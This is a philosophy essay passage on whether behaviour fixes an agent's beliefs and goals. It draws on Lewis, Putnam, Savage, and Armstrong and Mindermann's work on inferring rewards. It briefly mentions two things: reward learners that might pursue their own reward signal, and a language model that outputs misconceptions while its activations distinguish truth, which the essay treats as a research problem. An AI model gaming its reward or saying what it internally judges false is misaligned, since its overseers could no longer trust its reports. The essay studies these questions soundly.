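Lewis's remedy was to add "principles of humanity", under which we presume that a subject has the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that subject's life. These beliefs need not be true, so we should attribute many mistaken ones to someone who has lived among deceptions.

Elliott finds three kinds of presumption in Lewis's work. The first limits how much basic desires can vary. For example, craving a saucer of mud for no further reason would be unintelligible. The second limits which hypotheses people find plausible before they have any evidence. The third is eligibility, which Lewis also used to explain how words refer. It counts against gerrymandered contents, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

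Lewis used eligibility to answer a puzzle from Saul Kripke. Quaddition gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 if any of the numbers exceeds a certain limit. Kripke asked what makes it true that a student who has never met numbers that large intends to add and not to quadd. Lewis answered that the student intends to add by default, because addition is more natural. A person can intend to quadd, but only by saying or thinking something that fits badly with an intention to add.

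The donor's case is different because harming people is no more gerrymandered than helping them. As with the red and blue bins, the two readings can't be separated by eligibility, so Lewis needs the presumption about basic desires. By default, the donor counts as wanting to help people. They would count as wanting harm only if they did something the kinder reading has trouble explaining, such as hurting strangers they can see.

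Lewis regarded these presumptions as part of what it is to believe or desire something, not as discoveries about human psychology or guesses that interpreters make when they lack evidence. His view implies that two donors with the same inner workings and dispositions can't differ in whether they secretly want harm, even though it seems easy to imagine two who do.

It is also unclear how far the presumptions extend. Elliott traces them to folk psychology, the everyday understanding people use to explain and predict one another, and stresses that it offers few definite answers about unusual cases. We may be able to use it to judge what a person with an ordinary life is likely to want, but it is a poor guide to what a delivery robot would want to happen to its parcels once the truck has left.

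### Rationality and perception

Williams prefers to derive the missing constraint from rationality. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), he starts with the contents of perceptions and intentions, which he explains by their functions. The metal strip in a thermostat represents a certain temperature because its function is to bend at that temperature. Some human sensory states represent the world in roughly the same way. Given these contents, the correct interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires is the one that makes the person most rational.

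Rationality in this sense must be substantive as well as structural. Structural rationality means being consistent and choosing suitable means to one's ends, and a person who believes in a void outside the bubble can do both. Substantive rationality also requires responding well to reasons. Someone with ordinary experience who concludes that the world stops at the city limits has responded badly, so the reading on which Karl believes in a normal world is better. Williams includes moral reasons too, which count against the reading on which the donor wants to harm people. He adds that similar predictions about an alien mind would require an account of alien rationality, which we don't have.

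Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, considers this overkill. He doubts that being good at induction or morality has much to do with what someone's thoughts are about. We can easily imagine a completely amoral person with coherent beliefs and desires, and almost as easily one who never learns from experience. Someone who rejects even the simplest logical deductions is much harder to imagine. He takes this as evidence that deduction and the choice of means matter far more to our idea of an agent than induction and morality do.

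Chalmers would solve the bubble puzzle with a richer account of perception. Suppose someone's bubble extends for 100 meters. Within it, they can see that two things are one meter apart, and their concept of that distance can get its content from what they see. They can combine such distances to think that there are objects 200 meters away. This thought is about things outside the bubble, but its content comes entirely from concepts that apply inside it. Adding colors and other perceptual concepts leaves little of the puzzle unsolved.

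The proposal requires perceptions to have parts, somewhat as sentences have words, and some of these parts must represent spatial relations. It also requires a link that lets thoughts take on the contents of those parts. Chalmers thinks most theorists of perception and cognition would accept versions of these assumptions.

Williams (2021) answers in *Reply to Critics* that a perception's function fixes the content of the whole perception but not of its parts. Suppose a part's function is to respond whenever some two things are one meter apart. If we permute all objects and adjust the relation to match, as in Putnam's argument, some pair of objects stands in the new relation exactly when some pair is one meter apart. So the part's function doesn't determine which relation the part represents.

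A less drastic reinterpretation also causes trouble. It replaces the relation of being one meter apart with a relation that holds between things one meter apart if they are inside the bubble, and two meters apart if they are outside it. Nothing in the person's perceptual history distinguishes the two relations. Including the ancestors' experience only makes the bubble larger.

Williams accepts that a better theory of perception might deal with these cases, perhaps with help from older causal theories of reference. The alternative is to rely on substantive rationality. Chalmers's approach has the advantage of not assuming that people are good or sensible, but it works only for subjects whose perceptions and thoughts have the right kind of structure. A subject described only by the probabilities and values it assigns to whole worlds, as in Lewis's model, has no concept of distance to extend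 beyond the bubble.

### Two Karls and an emerald

In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci object to any theory on which the correct beliefs and desires are those that make a person most rational. Their argument depends on a dispute among philosophers over whether a body of evidence can permit more than one response or always supports exactly one.

Suppose that evidence can be permissive. Karl has found a few green emeralds in a quarry, and his evidence allows him either to believe that the next one will be green or to suspend judgment. A bold Karl would believe it, and a cautious Karl would suspend judgment. Both like green and blue emeralds equally, and both go looking for the next one, but the bold Karl is after a green emerald while the cautious Karl is partly hoping for a blue one. Both are fully rational. If all their other dispositions match as well, nothing in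 their evidence, actions or rationality explains why their beliefs differ.

Suppose that evidence always supports exactly one set of beliefs. We can then ascribe those beliefs to Karl and choose whatever desires would make his actions sensible. This would make Karl and everyone else perfectly rational, which is absurd. The theory could avoid this result if many desires were irrational in themselves, but it is hard to find examples beyond the saucer of mud, and Buchanan and Dogramaci doubt there are any.

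They set moral cases aside, so this part of their argument doesn't apply to the donor, whose desire for harm Williams can count as irrational. It does apply to a preference between colors or between bins. Elliott would add that Lewis never required people to be as rational as possible, only rational enough to make sense. This looser standard allows Karl to make mistakes, but it also excludes fewer interpretations.

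It is less clear that the two Karls could share all their dispositions. Buchanan and Dogramaci's first argument lets them have the same desires. If they do, the bold Karl should accept worse odds than the cautious Karl would when betting that the emerald is green. But if their desires can differ too, even an unlimited series of bets may not tell them apart.

### Trading probability against utility

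Assume the emerald is either green or blue. The cautious Karl gives each color a probability of 0.5. Winning a bet on green has a utility of 4 for him, winning a bet on blue has a utility of 6, and losing either has a utility of 0. The bets' expected utilities are therefore 2 and 3, so he prefers to bet on blue.

To construct a bold Karl who makes the same choices, we multiply the probability of green by 1.6, which gives 0.8, and the probability of blue by 0.4, which gives 0.2. We then divide the utility of every prize by 1.6 if the emerald is green and by 0.4 if it is blue.

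| | Cautious Karl | Bold Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of green | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of blue | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Utility of winning the bet on green | 4 | 2.5 |
| Utility of winning the bet on blue | 6 | 15 |
| Value of the bet on green | 2 | 2 |
| Value of the bet on blue | 3 | 3 |

The bold Karl thinks blue is unlikely, but prizes matter much more to him if the emerald is blue. The same method works for any number of states and any positive weights. If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, we divide them by their sum. This divides the expected utility of every bet by the same number, so it doesn't change any choices.

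The two Karls make the same choices because the differences between their states of mind compensate for each other. Their states of mind are not isomorphic, because relabeling cannot turn probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.8 and 0.2.

The two Karls also make the same choice after new evidence. Suppose a geologist gives a report that has probability 0.9 if the emerald is green and 0.3 if it is blue. The cautious Karl's probability of green rises to 0.75, and his bets on green and blue are now worth 3 and 1.5. The bold Karl's probability rises to about 0.92, and his bets are worth about 2.31 and 1.15. Both Karls switch from blue to green, and both value the bet on green twice as much as the bet on blue. Updating on the report multiplies each Karl's probabilities by the same likelihoods before rescaling, so the weights of 1.6 and 0.4 still cancel out.

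Leonard Savage's theory of choice, published in 1954, seems to rule out the bold Karl. Savage proved that exactly one set of probabilities represents a person's preferences among bets if those preferences satisfy certain axioms and the utility of a prize doesn't depend on the state in which the person receives it. The bold Karl violates the second condition, because a prize with a utility of 4 for the cautious Karl has a utility of 2.5 for the bold Karl if the emerald is green and 10 if it is blue.

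However, the condition concerns how we represent preferences and does not follow from the preferences themselves. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains that the bold Karl satisfies all of Savage's axioms, including the two that are supposed to make utility independent of the state. Roughly, the first requires that a person who prefers one prize to another does so in every state, and the second requires that the choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Both Karls have the same preferences, so if one satisfies the axioms, so does the other. We could even represent everyone who satisfies them as having the same probabilities and differing only in their utilities.

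Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane had been making this point since 1990. As Baccelli reports, they argued that no pattern of preferences among bets can express the assumption that utility is independent of the state. They also found it hard to justify treating probabilities as meaningful apart from the utilities that go with them.

The probabilities we infer from someone's bets depend on which currency we assume has the same utility in every state. Suppose that the cautious Karl's utility is proportional to dollars, and that a casino token is worth $4 if the emerald is green and $1 if it is blue. A bet that pays one token on green is worth $2 to him, and a bet that pays one token on blue is worth 50 cents. If we assume that a dollar has the same utility in both states, his probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. If we assume that a token has the same utility in both states, his probabilities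 must be 0.8 and 0.2, because the first bet is worth four times as much to him as the second. Both assumptions fit his choices, so we can't use his choices to decide between them.

Baccelli adds that choices can't show whether an agent considers a state impossible. A robot that never takes precautions against a flood may give floods a probability of zero, or it may consider them quite likely but value all outcomes equally once the warehouse is under water.

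The trade leaves more of a person's desires intact than Lewis's swap does. Dividing all the utilities in a state by the same positive number can't reverse their order, so the two Karls rank prizes the same way whatever the color of the emerald. Baccelli concludes that choices reveal desires, at least in states that affect the person's choices, but leave beliefs essentially unidentified. That conclusion depends on knowing which prizes a person is choosing between. Lewis's swap changes what happens outside the person's view, so it can reverse the donor's desires while leaving the whole collection of probabilities unchanged.

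Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that observing agents who can influence what happens is not enough in general to identify their beliefs. A manager might work hard because they believe it makes a profit likely, but effort can also change how much they enjoy success, and a difference in one can offset a difference in the other. If failure is worth nothing to the manager, hard work has the same expected utility whether it gives a 0.5 chance of a success worth 4 or a 0.8 chance of a success worth 2.5.

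## Can systems that behave identically pursue different ends?

The cautious Karl and the bold Karl place the same bets, although their probabilities and utilities differ. Philosophers and AI researchers have described other pairs that respond identically to every input but seem to have different goals. Some of these pairs are two systems in different surroundings, while others are one system described in two ways.

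### Two copies of one program

Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, imagines two copies of a program sharing an environment, each with a goal such as "gain resources". Each copy gathers resources for itself, so the two push the world toward different states. Skalse defines optimizing a utility function as pushing the world toward states with higher utility, so the copies optimize different utility functions even though their code is identical.

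Suppose two robots, A and B, run the same program and compete for ten batteries. We can write (7, 3) for the state in which A has seven batteries and B has three. A's utility function gives this state a 7 and B's gives it a 3. In general, *u*ᴬ(*x*, *y*) = *x* and *u*ᴮ(*x*, *y*) = *y*, so *u*ᴬ(*x*, *y*) = *u*ᴮ(*y*, *x*). The two functions are isomorphic because exchanging the robots' holdings turns one into the other. The robots also have the same dispositions, since B would respond to any series of inputs exactly as A would. Their movements differ only because they stand in different places and receive different inputs.

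Robert Miles, in a comment on the post, traced the difference to words like "me". An instruction such as "maximize the resources that I control" isn't a function of world states until we know which agent "I" refers to. Another commenter, Vaniver, compared this to a pointer, a piece of data that gives the location of something else. If Bob is a clone of Alice and each wants dollars in their own wallet, Bob's pointer still leads to his own wallet rather than Alice's.

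Linda Linsefors gave a simpler example. Two copies of a reward learner each try to increase their own reward signal, and these signals are physically separate things in the world. An action that raises one may do nothing to the other. (The example assumes that the learners pursue the signal itself, which training with rewards doesn't guarantee.)

Chris van Merwijk thought that identical agents in different places, such as two worms, would have different utility functions even if they had no way to represent themselves. A commenter named philh objected that on Skalse's definition, such agents would be optimizing the same function through different actions. Which of them is right depends on the goal. Two robots that carry parcels to the red bin from opposite ends of a warehouse drive in opposite directions, but they work toward the same outcome, with every parcel in that bin. Two worms that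 crawl away from salt are more like the robots with the batteries, because each worm moves only itself away from the salt.

Skalse's conclusion also depends on treating a utility function as a function of world states alone. Lewis held that the contents of beliefs and desires can be egocentric, meaning that they are properties a subject believes it has or wants to have. On this view, A and B want the same thing, which is to be a robot with many batteries. We could write their shared goal as a function that takes a world and an agent in it and returns the number of batteries the agent holds. Whether the copies have one goal or two therefore depends partly on how we define a utility function, but they will compete for the last battery either way.

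The commenter cousin_it doubted that very intelligent copies would compete. Before receiving any input, each copy could reason that it might turn out to be either robot, and replace its goal with a weighted sum of both robots' utilities. With equal weights, every division of the ten batteries is worth 5, while a fight that destroys four batteries leaves an outcome worth only 3, so the copies would avoid fighting. Skalse replied that any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate if they would lose less by enforcing a deal than by fighting. Van Merwijk added that a copy might not know about the others, or might be unable to change its goal without outside equipment or a major redesign. Copies that merge their goals still started with different ones, at least as functions of world states.

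### Crossed wires

One program can also fill different bins if we change how it connects to the world. In the mirrored warehouse, the red bin is on the left and the blue bin is on the right. At the junction, the delivery robot's program sends signal L, which normally makes the robot turn left. At the end of the lane, the program checks the camera. It releases the parcel if it receives signal 1, which normally comes from red light, and keeps the parcel if it receives signal 2, which normally comes from blue light.

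An electrician now swaps either the wires to the motors, so that signal L turns the robot right, or the wires from the color sensors, so that blue light produces signal 1 and red light produces signal 2.

| Crossed wires | Signal sent at the junction | Robot arrives at | Signal from the camera | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | L | red bin | 1 | parcel in the red bin |
| motors | L | blue bin | 2 | robot keeps the parcel |
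| color sensors | L | red bin | 2 | robot keeps the parcel |
| motors and color sensors | L | blue bin | 1 | parcel in the blue bin |

The program gives the same outputs for the same inputs in all four rows. When the electrician crosses both sets of wires, even the program's log for the day stays the same. It shows that the program sent L, received 1 and released the parcel, so nobody could tell from it which bin the parcel is in. If the right lane were longer than the left, the log would show a longer trip, but the program would still respond to each input the same way.

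It isn't obvious whether the rewired robot now aims for the blue bin or still aims for the red bin and keeps missing it. Lewis's principles of fit depend on a state's typical causes and effects, and he judges what is typical by looking at the subject at other times and in other circumstances, and at other creatures of the same kind. Suppose one robot in a fleet of a thousand has crossed wires. In robots of that kind, signal 1 still typically comes from red light, so this robot is aiming for the red bin and failing. If the factory crosses the wires in every robot, signal 1 typically comes from blue light, so the robots are aiming for the blue bin and succeeding. The same robot could belong to either fleet, and if half the robots in a fleet have crossed wires, it is unclear which cause is typical.

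The example shows that identical programs can serve different ends, but it doesn't show that identical robots can. At the same junction, an ordinary robot and a rewired one contain programs that behave alike, but one robot drives left and the other drives right. The robots therefore behave differently even in the narrow sense, if we count the light entering the lens as the input and the turning of the wheels as the output.

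### Twin Earth and two towns called Castlemaine

Putnam's Twin Earth example keeps the whole person the same and changes only the surroundings. *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) sets it in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemical makeup of the liquid in the lakes. Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings, but Putnam held that "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. People who point at a glass and call its contents water mean whatever is the same liquid as most of what they and their neighbors call water. Finding out what that liquid is may take a great deal of research.

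Putnam calls a psychological state narrow if a person could be in it without anyone or anything else existing. Ordinary jealousy is a wide state, because being jealous of one person's regard for another requires those people to exist. The two Oscars share all their narrow states, so Putnam concluded that narrow states don't determine what a word refers to.

In another example, Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly alike. He then imagined a Twin Earth where the two words have swapped meanings. Suppose he and his duplicate each phone a nursery to order an "elm." They make the same sounds, but the nursery on Earth delivers an elm and the one on Twin Earth delivers a beech. Neither customer would notice if the nurseries switched deliveries, but a botanist would.

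*'Water' and 'Water'* (2025) objects that Putnam's argument works only if both Oscars use the same word, since two different words can easily sound alike and refer to different things. It is also hard to say what would make them the same word. It can't be a shared meaning, because Putnam concludes that the meanings differ, and if it were a shared sound, Oscar would be using a different word whenever a cold changed his voice. This objection matters less for goals than for language, because we can ask what each customer was trying to buy without deciding whether they share the word "elm".

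The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Putnam's argument was about words and that philosophers later applied it to thoughts. Lewis discusses a similar case about belief, in which Fred and Ted have each heard of a pretty town named Castlemaine, but they have heard of different towns at opposite ends of the earth. Their inner states play the same roles, so Lewis says they have the same content in a narrow psychological sense. Each man believes he has heard of a pretty town with that name, but only Fred believes that Castlemaine, Victoria, is pretty.

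Suppose both men also want to visit Castlemaine. On Lewis's account, each wants to visit the town he has heard of under that name. They share this desire, just as the two robots share a desire for many batteries, but they must travel to different places to satisfy it.

Whether the Oscars have different ends depends on which kind of content we count. Externalists hold that the contents of thoughts depend partly on a person's surroundings, which implies that Oscar wants H₂O and his duplicate wants XYZ. This is the more popular view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*. Internalists such as Chalmers and Gabriel Segal defend narrow contents, which depend only on the person's body or brain. According to *Content, Mental*, Jerry Fodor and Brian Loar accepted both kinds. On their view, the Oscars' thoughts share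 narrow contents but differ in the contents that depend on surroundings.

Whether Oscar and his duplicate have different ends may depend on the desire. If Oscar only wants to quench his thirst, XYZ will do just as well, and it seems strained to say that the two are after different things. But if he wants a sample of the liquid in his local lake, a bottle of XYZ won't do, even if he never finds out. Twin Earth is therefore better evidence of different ends when people want a particular thing or kind than when they want what it can do for them.

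### One robot and several planners

In the examples of the copies, the wires and the two planets, something outside the matching systems differs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even one agent in one environment can have opposite goals ascribed to it. Inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer rewards from behavior, usually assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. A method that allows for systematic mistakes has to infer both the reward function R and the planner *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (*p*, R) fits an agent if *p*(R) is the agent's policy.

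Suppose a robot at a junction can go to the red bin or the blue bin, and always goes to the red one. The following pairs all fit this behavior.

| Planner | Reward for red | Reward for blue | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | red |
| perfectly bad: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | red |
| indifferent: goes to the red bin whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | red |
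| indifferent: goes to the red bin whatever the rewards | 0 | 1 | red |

According to the first row, the robot wants to use the red bin and succeeds. According to the second, it wants to avoid the red bin and always fails. In the last two rows, a built-in habit takes it to the red bin, whether it wants nothing or prefers the blue bin.

The same construction works for any policy in any number of situations. Let the reward be 1 for the action the policy takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. A planner that maximizes immediate reward then reproduces the policy. To reverse any pair of planner *p* and reward R, Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so −*p*(R) = *p*(−R). Then −*p*(−R) = *p*(R), so the reversed pair (−*p*, −R) always predicts the same action as the original.

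More experiments won't distinguish the perfect planner from the perfectly bad planner with the opposite rewards. Suppose the robot can also make no delivery, and the perfect planner's rewards are 1 for red, 3/4 for blue and 0 for no delivery, while the perfectly bad planner's are −1, −3/4 and 0. If someone closes the red bin, the perfect planner goes to the blue bin because 3/4 is the highest reward left, and the perfectly bad planner goes there because −3/4 is the lowest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and so has nothing more to learn from its actions.

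This result covers all six readings of the delivery robot's ranking. Reading 6 reverses reading 1 (red bin, then blue bin, then no delivery), and it fits the robot's behavior if the planner always picks the lowest-ranked option. Reading 2 ranks the blue bin above the red bin, and it fits if the planner swaps the two bins' rewards before picking the highest. In general, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every reward function and every policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof is one line long, because an indifferent planner can output the given policy whatever the reward function is.

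As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, behavior alone leaves the reward function open, but assuming a particular planner removes most of the freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers agents that are "soft-optimal", which means roughly that they choose better actions more often. If we know the environment and the discount factor β, such an agent's behavior determines its reward function up to a change of the form

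R′(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β × the average of Φ(*t*),

where *t* is the next state and Φ gives each state a number. For example, let Φ be 10 in one aisle and 0 elsewhere, and let β be 0.9. The robot loses 9 points when it enters the aisle and gains 10 points one step later, which are worth 9 at the time of entry. The two cancel out, so the change doesn't affect how much better one action is than another. It can't turn a robot that prefers the red bin into one that prefers the blue bin, but a change of planner can.

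A second robot that wants to help the first can't play it safe either. Suppose one bin is worth 1 to the first robot and the other is worth −1, but the helper doesn't know which. If it picks the wrong bin, it does 2 points worse than if it had picked the right one. If it flips a coin, it does 1 point worse on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that no policy can do better than this in general. For any policy, some reward function makes the helper's shortfall at least half of the worst possible one.

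### Why simplicity doesn't pick the sensible description

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair, as scientists prefer simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits determines the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A short piece of code can then use the policy to build the indifferent planner, or the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does.

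Suppose the simplest pair that fits a person takes 10,000 bits, computing the policy from it takes 50 more, and building the indifferent planner takes another 50. The indifferent pair then takes at most 10,100 bits. The sensible pair, which describes what the person really wants and how they fall short, takes at least 10,000, so it can be at most 100 bits shorter than the indifferent pair and may be much longer.

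Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the description of a sensible pair of planner and reward is much longer than that of the policy, because it contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this bias is in each case, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The indifferent planner contains no such information, because no choice is a mistake when the reward is zero for everything. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Americans and Indians have explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about what is rational when they hear an argument.

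This part of the case is weaker than the theorem, because the sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behavior. If people's brains contain something like desires and a method for pursuing them, describing those may take fewer bits than describing the behavior in any other way. The indifferent planner would then have to include the same description and would be slightly longer. Facts about biases would follow from the sensible pair without extra bits.

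Even so, simplicity couldn't separate the sensible pair from its reversal. "Choose the highest reward" and "choose the lowest reward" are equally short instructions, and changing the sign of every reward doesn't lengthen the list of rewards. Which numbers we treat as positive is also arbitrary, like which voltage stood for True in the electronic gate. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that a programming language could be rigged to make the sensible pair shortest, but then the choice of language, rather than simplicity, would single out that pair.

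Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which is about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone still allows a reward of zero for everything, which is as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table. But a mixed pair could still meet this requirement by using a built-in policy in some situations and maximizing rewards in the rest, since this allows the complexity to be divided in any proportion.

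### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the argument, describes an agent that presses button 0 until an outsider presses a button marked X. The agent then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and then it returns to button 0. The agent may want to press button 0, in which case X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing. All three accounts fit the agent's behavior, even though we know its entire algorithm.

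One commenter replied that this agent has no more values than a retractable pen, which also switches between two modes when someone presses a button. The commenter thought it makes sense to describe an agent in terms of rewards if it predicts the results of its actions and picks the best, as a chess program does. For anything else, a reward function is at most a mathematical convenience. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about people from this agent alone. The objection doesn't apply to the robot with the perfect or perfectly bad planner, since both planners compare the rewards of the available actions.

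Another commenter suggested assuming that agents learn from experience. Suppose a toddler choosing between a cupcake and a cricket eats the cricket at first and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If practice improves choices, the toddler prefers the cupcake, and we can start to treat smiles as a sign of success. But the toddler's behavior alone doesn't rule out that the toddler prefers crickets and gets worse at choosing with practice.

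Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because they concern what counts as a reasonable choice and can't be derived from observation alone. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. A follow-up post, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that these assumptions can pick out a reasonable reward function without being complex. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes to learn how behavior relates to reward from tasks where the rewards are already known. This avoids describing the planner in advance, but someone still has to say what people wanted in those tasks.

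### Different surroundings or different descriptions

The planner pairs differ from the other examples in what an observer could find out.

| Example | What is the same | What differs | Could an observer see a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies | the program and its responses | which machine "me" refers to | yes, in who ends up with the batteries |
| crossed wires | the program and its responses | the links to the sensors and motors | yes, in which bin fills up |
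| Twin Earth | the person's inner states and movements | the liquid in the lakes | yes, with a chemical test |
| planner pairs | the agent and its surroundings | the description | no |

In the first three examples, narrow behavior is the same but wide behavior can differ. The systems respond identically and still seem to have different ends. A defender of the embedding reply can deny that these are counterexamples, because the reply relies on a machine's links to the world as well as its responses. Those links differ between the two copies, the two robots and the two planets, so the reply implies that their ends may differ.

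This answer is right about the copies and the wires, but it shows how much information the embedding reply requires. An engineer with a complete log of the program's signals but no wiring diagram can't tell which bin the robot fills. Twin Earth also requires the assumption that causal links to the local liquid help determine what Oscar wants. Putnam relied on such links in 1975, but by 1980 he was arguing that we can reinterpret "causes" like any other word.

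Despite these differences, we need only one explanation of how the program works. Together with the wiring diagram, it explains why one robot fills the red bin and another fills the blue bin. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) similarly argues that psychologists can describe what they want to explain in terms of a person's surroundings and still explain it by states identified without mentioning those surroundings.

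The planner pairs are a more serious problem for the embedding reply, because no change to the warehouse would make them behave differently from each other. The perfectly bad planner consistently acts against its own goal, so defenders of the reply can rule it out only by assuming that the robot is at least fairly competent.

That is a modest assumption for a machine. An ordinary incompetent robot would sometimes reach its goal by luck. A robot that gets the worst result every time has to predict the consequences of its actions as accurately as a perfect planner. Most people would say that such a robot has the opposite goal.

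It is harder to know what to assume about people, because they can make systematic mistakes without always choosing the worst option. Someone who smokes every day and says they want to quit may want to quit but plan badly, or may want to smoke and misdescribe that desire. Assuming that people are generally competent favors the second explanation, but many smokers would insist on the first.

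## Can a system's internal workings decide between interpretations?

Behavioral tests can't distinguish a robot that picks the action with the highest stored reward from one that stores the same rewards with opposite signs and picks the action with the lowest. But an engineer who inspected the two robots' internals would find different numbers and different programs.

### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a giant lookup table that lists a response to every possible series of inputs. Chalmers says the usual lesson is that such a table might have all of our behavioral dispositions but none of our beliefs.

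A lookup table for the delivery robot would need a row for each series of signals its sensors could send. With two possible signals at each step, there are two series of length one, four of length two and eight of length three, so a table covering three steps needs 14 rows. A table covering sixty steps needs more than two billion billion. We could fill in the rows by running a planning robot on every series and recording what it does. A robot that used this table would act exactly like the planner, but it would have no map and would never compare two bins.

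Nobody could build a table large enough to imitate a person, but the argument requires only that such a table be possible in principle. If the planner wants the parcel in the red bin and the table wants nothing, then what a system wants depends on more than its dispositions. A defender of revealed preference theory would reply that the two robots have the same preferences.

We can learn a lot from behavior without learning what produces it. Levine presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that choose well in many altered versions of an environment. If we know such an agent's objective, we can work out a causal model of the environment from its choices. For example, suppose an agent picks one of two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which works. We vary the probability of the condition and note the probability at which the agent switches treatments. The two treatments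 must have equal expected utility there, which gives us an equation for the agent's implicit estimates of their effects. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent stores these estimates anywhere, since a lookup table that made the same choices would give us the same equation.

### Armstrong on looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards applies to an observer who knows only an agent's policy. Armstrong later argued that looking inside the algorithm can get around the theorem, because two algorithms with the same policy can have different preferences. People often build a mental model of a real or imagined situation and label some outcomes in it as better or worse. Armstrong treats a model together with such a label as a building block of a preference. The robot with the lookup table has no models, so it has no preferences of this kind.

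This proposal needs the extra normative assumption that the labels correspond to what the agent really prefers once we have combined them and resolved any conflicts. Suppose an engineer finds the number 1 stored for the red bin, 3/4 for the blue bin and 0 for no delivery, along with a routine that picks the largest number. As with the perfectly bad planner, the numbers could still measure how bad the outcomes are, with the routine choosing the worst. That description is strained but consistent with the program.

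It can also be hard to tell which labels belong to the agent. A robot that shares its warehouse with a rival might store the rival's ranking to predict where the rival will go. The robot's memory then contains two rankings, and we would probably say its own is the one that controls its wheels. People are harder to divide up because reflexes also control their muscles. Armstrong doesn't count reflexes as values, but does count people's attitudes to their own reflexes. He also hoped that neuroscience could confirm that people are sincere when they call anchoring a mistake.

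### Inferential role

Chalmers thinks the content of a thought depends on perception and on the thought's role in reasoning. Many philosophers assume thoughts consist of reusable inner symbols, much as sentences consist of words. The symbol for red in the thought "the left bin is red" would occur again in "red bins fill up on Mondays". A symbol's inferential role is the pattern of steps from thought to thought in which it occurs.

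In Chalmers's account, some symbols get their content from perception. The rest get whatever content best makes certain key inferences valid (a valid inference never leads from truth to falsehood). Chalmers also allows a version without inner symbols, in which whole mental states have inferential roles.

Logical words are the standard example. Suppose a system has a symbol ∗ that joins two thoughts, and it accepts A∗B exactly when it accepts both A and B. If accepting a thought means holding it true, ∗ means "and". It can't mean "or", because "A or B" can be true when A is false.

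However, the same steps fit a reversed reading, in which accepting a thought means holding it false. On that reading, ∗ means "or", because "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false. The electronic gate that computes either conjunction or disjunction has the same ambiguity.

Perception can settle whether accepting a symbol means holding it true. Suppose a symbol R means that the light is red, and the system accepts R exactly when it sees red light. Unless the system is always wrong about what it sees, accepting R must mean holding it true. This works only if perception fixes what R means, but Williams doubted that the function of a whole perception determines the contents of its parts.

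### More structure to relabel

A complete diagram of a program's states and the steps between them only adds more structure. Newman's objection to Russell applies to it too, since anything with enough parts can be matched to the diagram. For example, the robot with crossed wires runs a program with the same diagram as an ordinary robot's, but it fills the blue bin instead of the red one.

The diagram can still show that a machine has no stored ranking, or that it stores three outcomes and treats two as tied. But to find out which bin *a* stands for, we also need to know how the program connects to the world.

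Tools for studying neural networks have a similar limit. A network's activations are the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it processes an input, and researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that tries to find such directions by describing each set of activations as a combination of only a few of them. Levine explains that even under ideal conditions, the mathematics determines the directions only up to relabeling and rescaling. For example, the activations (4, 2) are 2 times (2, 1) but also −2 times (−2, −1), so if we allow negative amounts, we can't say which way the direction points. Researchers name the directions by checking which inputs activate them, so the names depend on connections to the world.

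### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers ran into a simple case of this ambiguity when they tried to find out what language models treat as true. A model may output a common misconception even if its activations distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find that distinction without using any correct answers.

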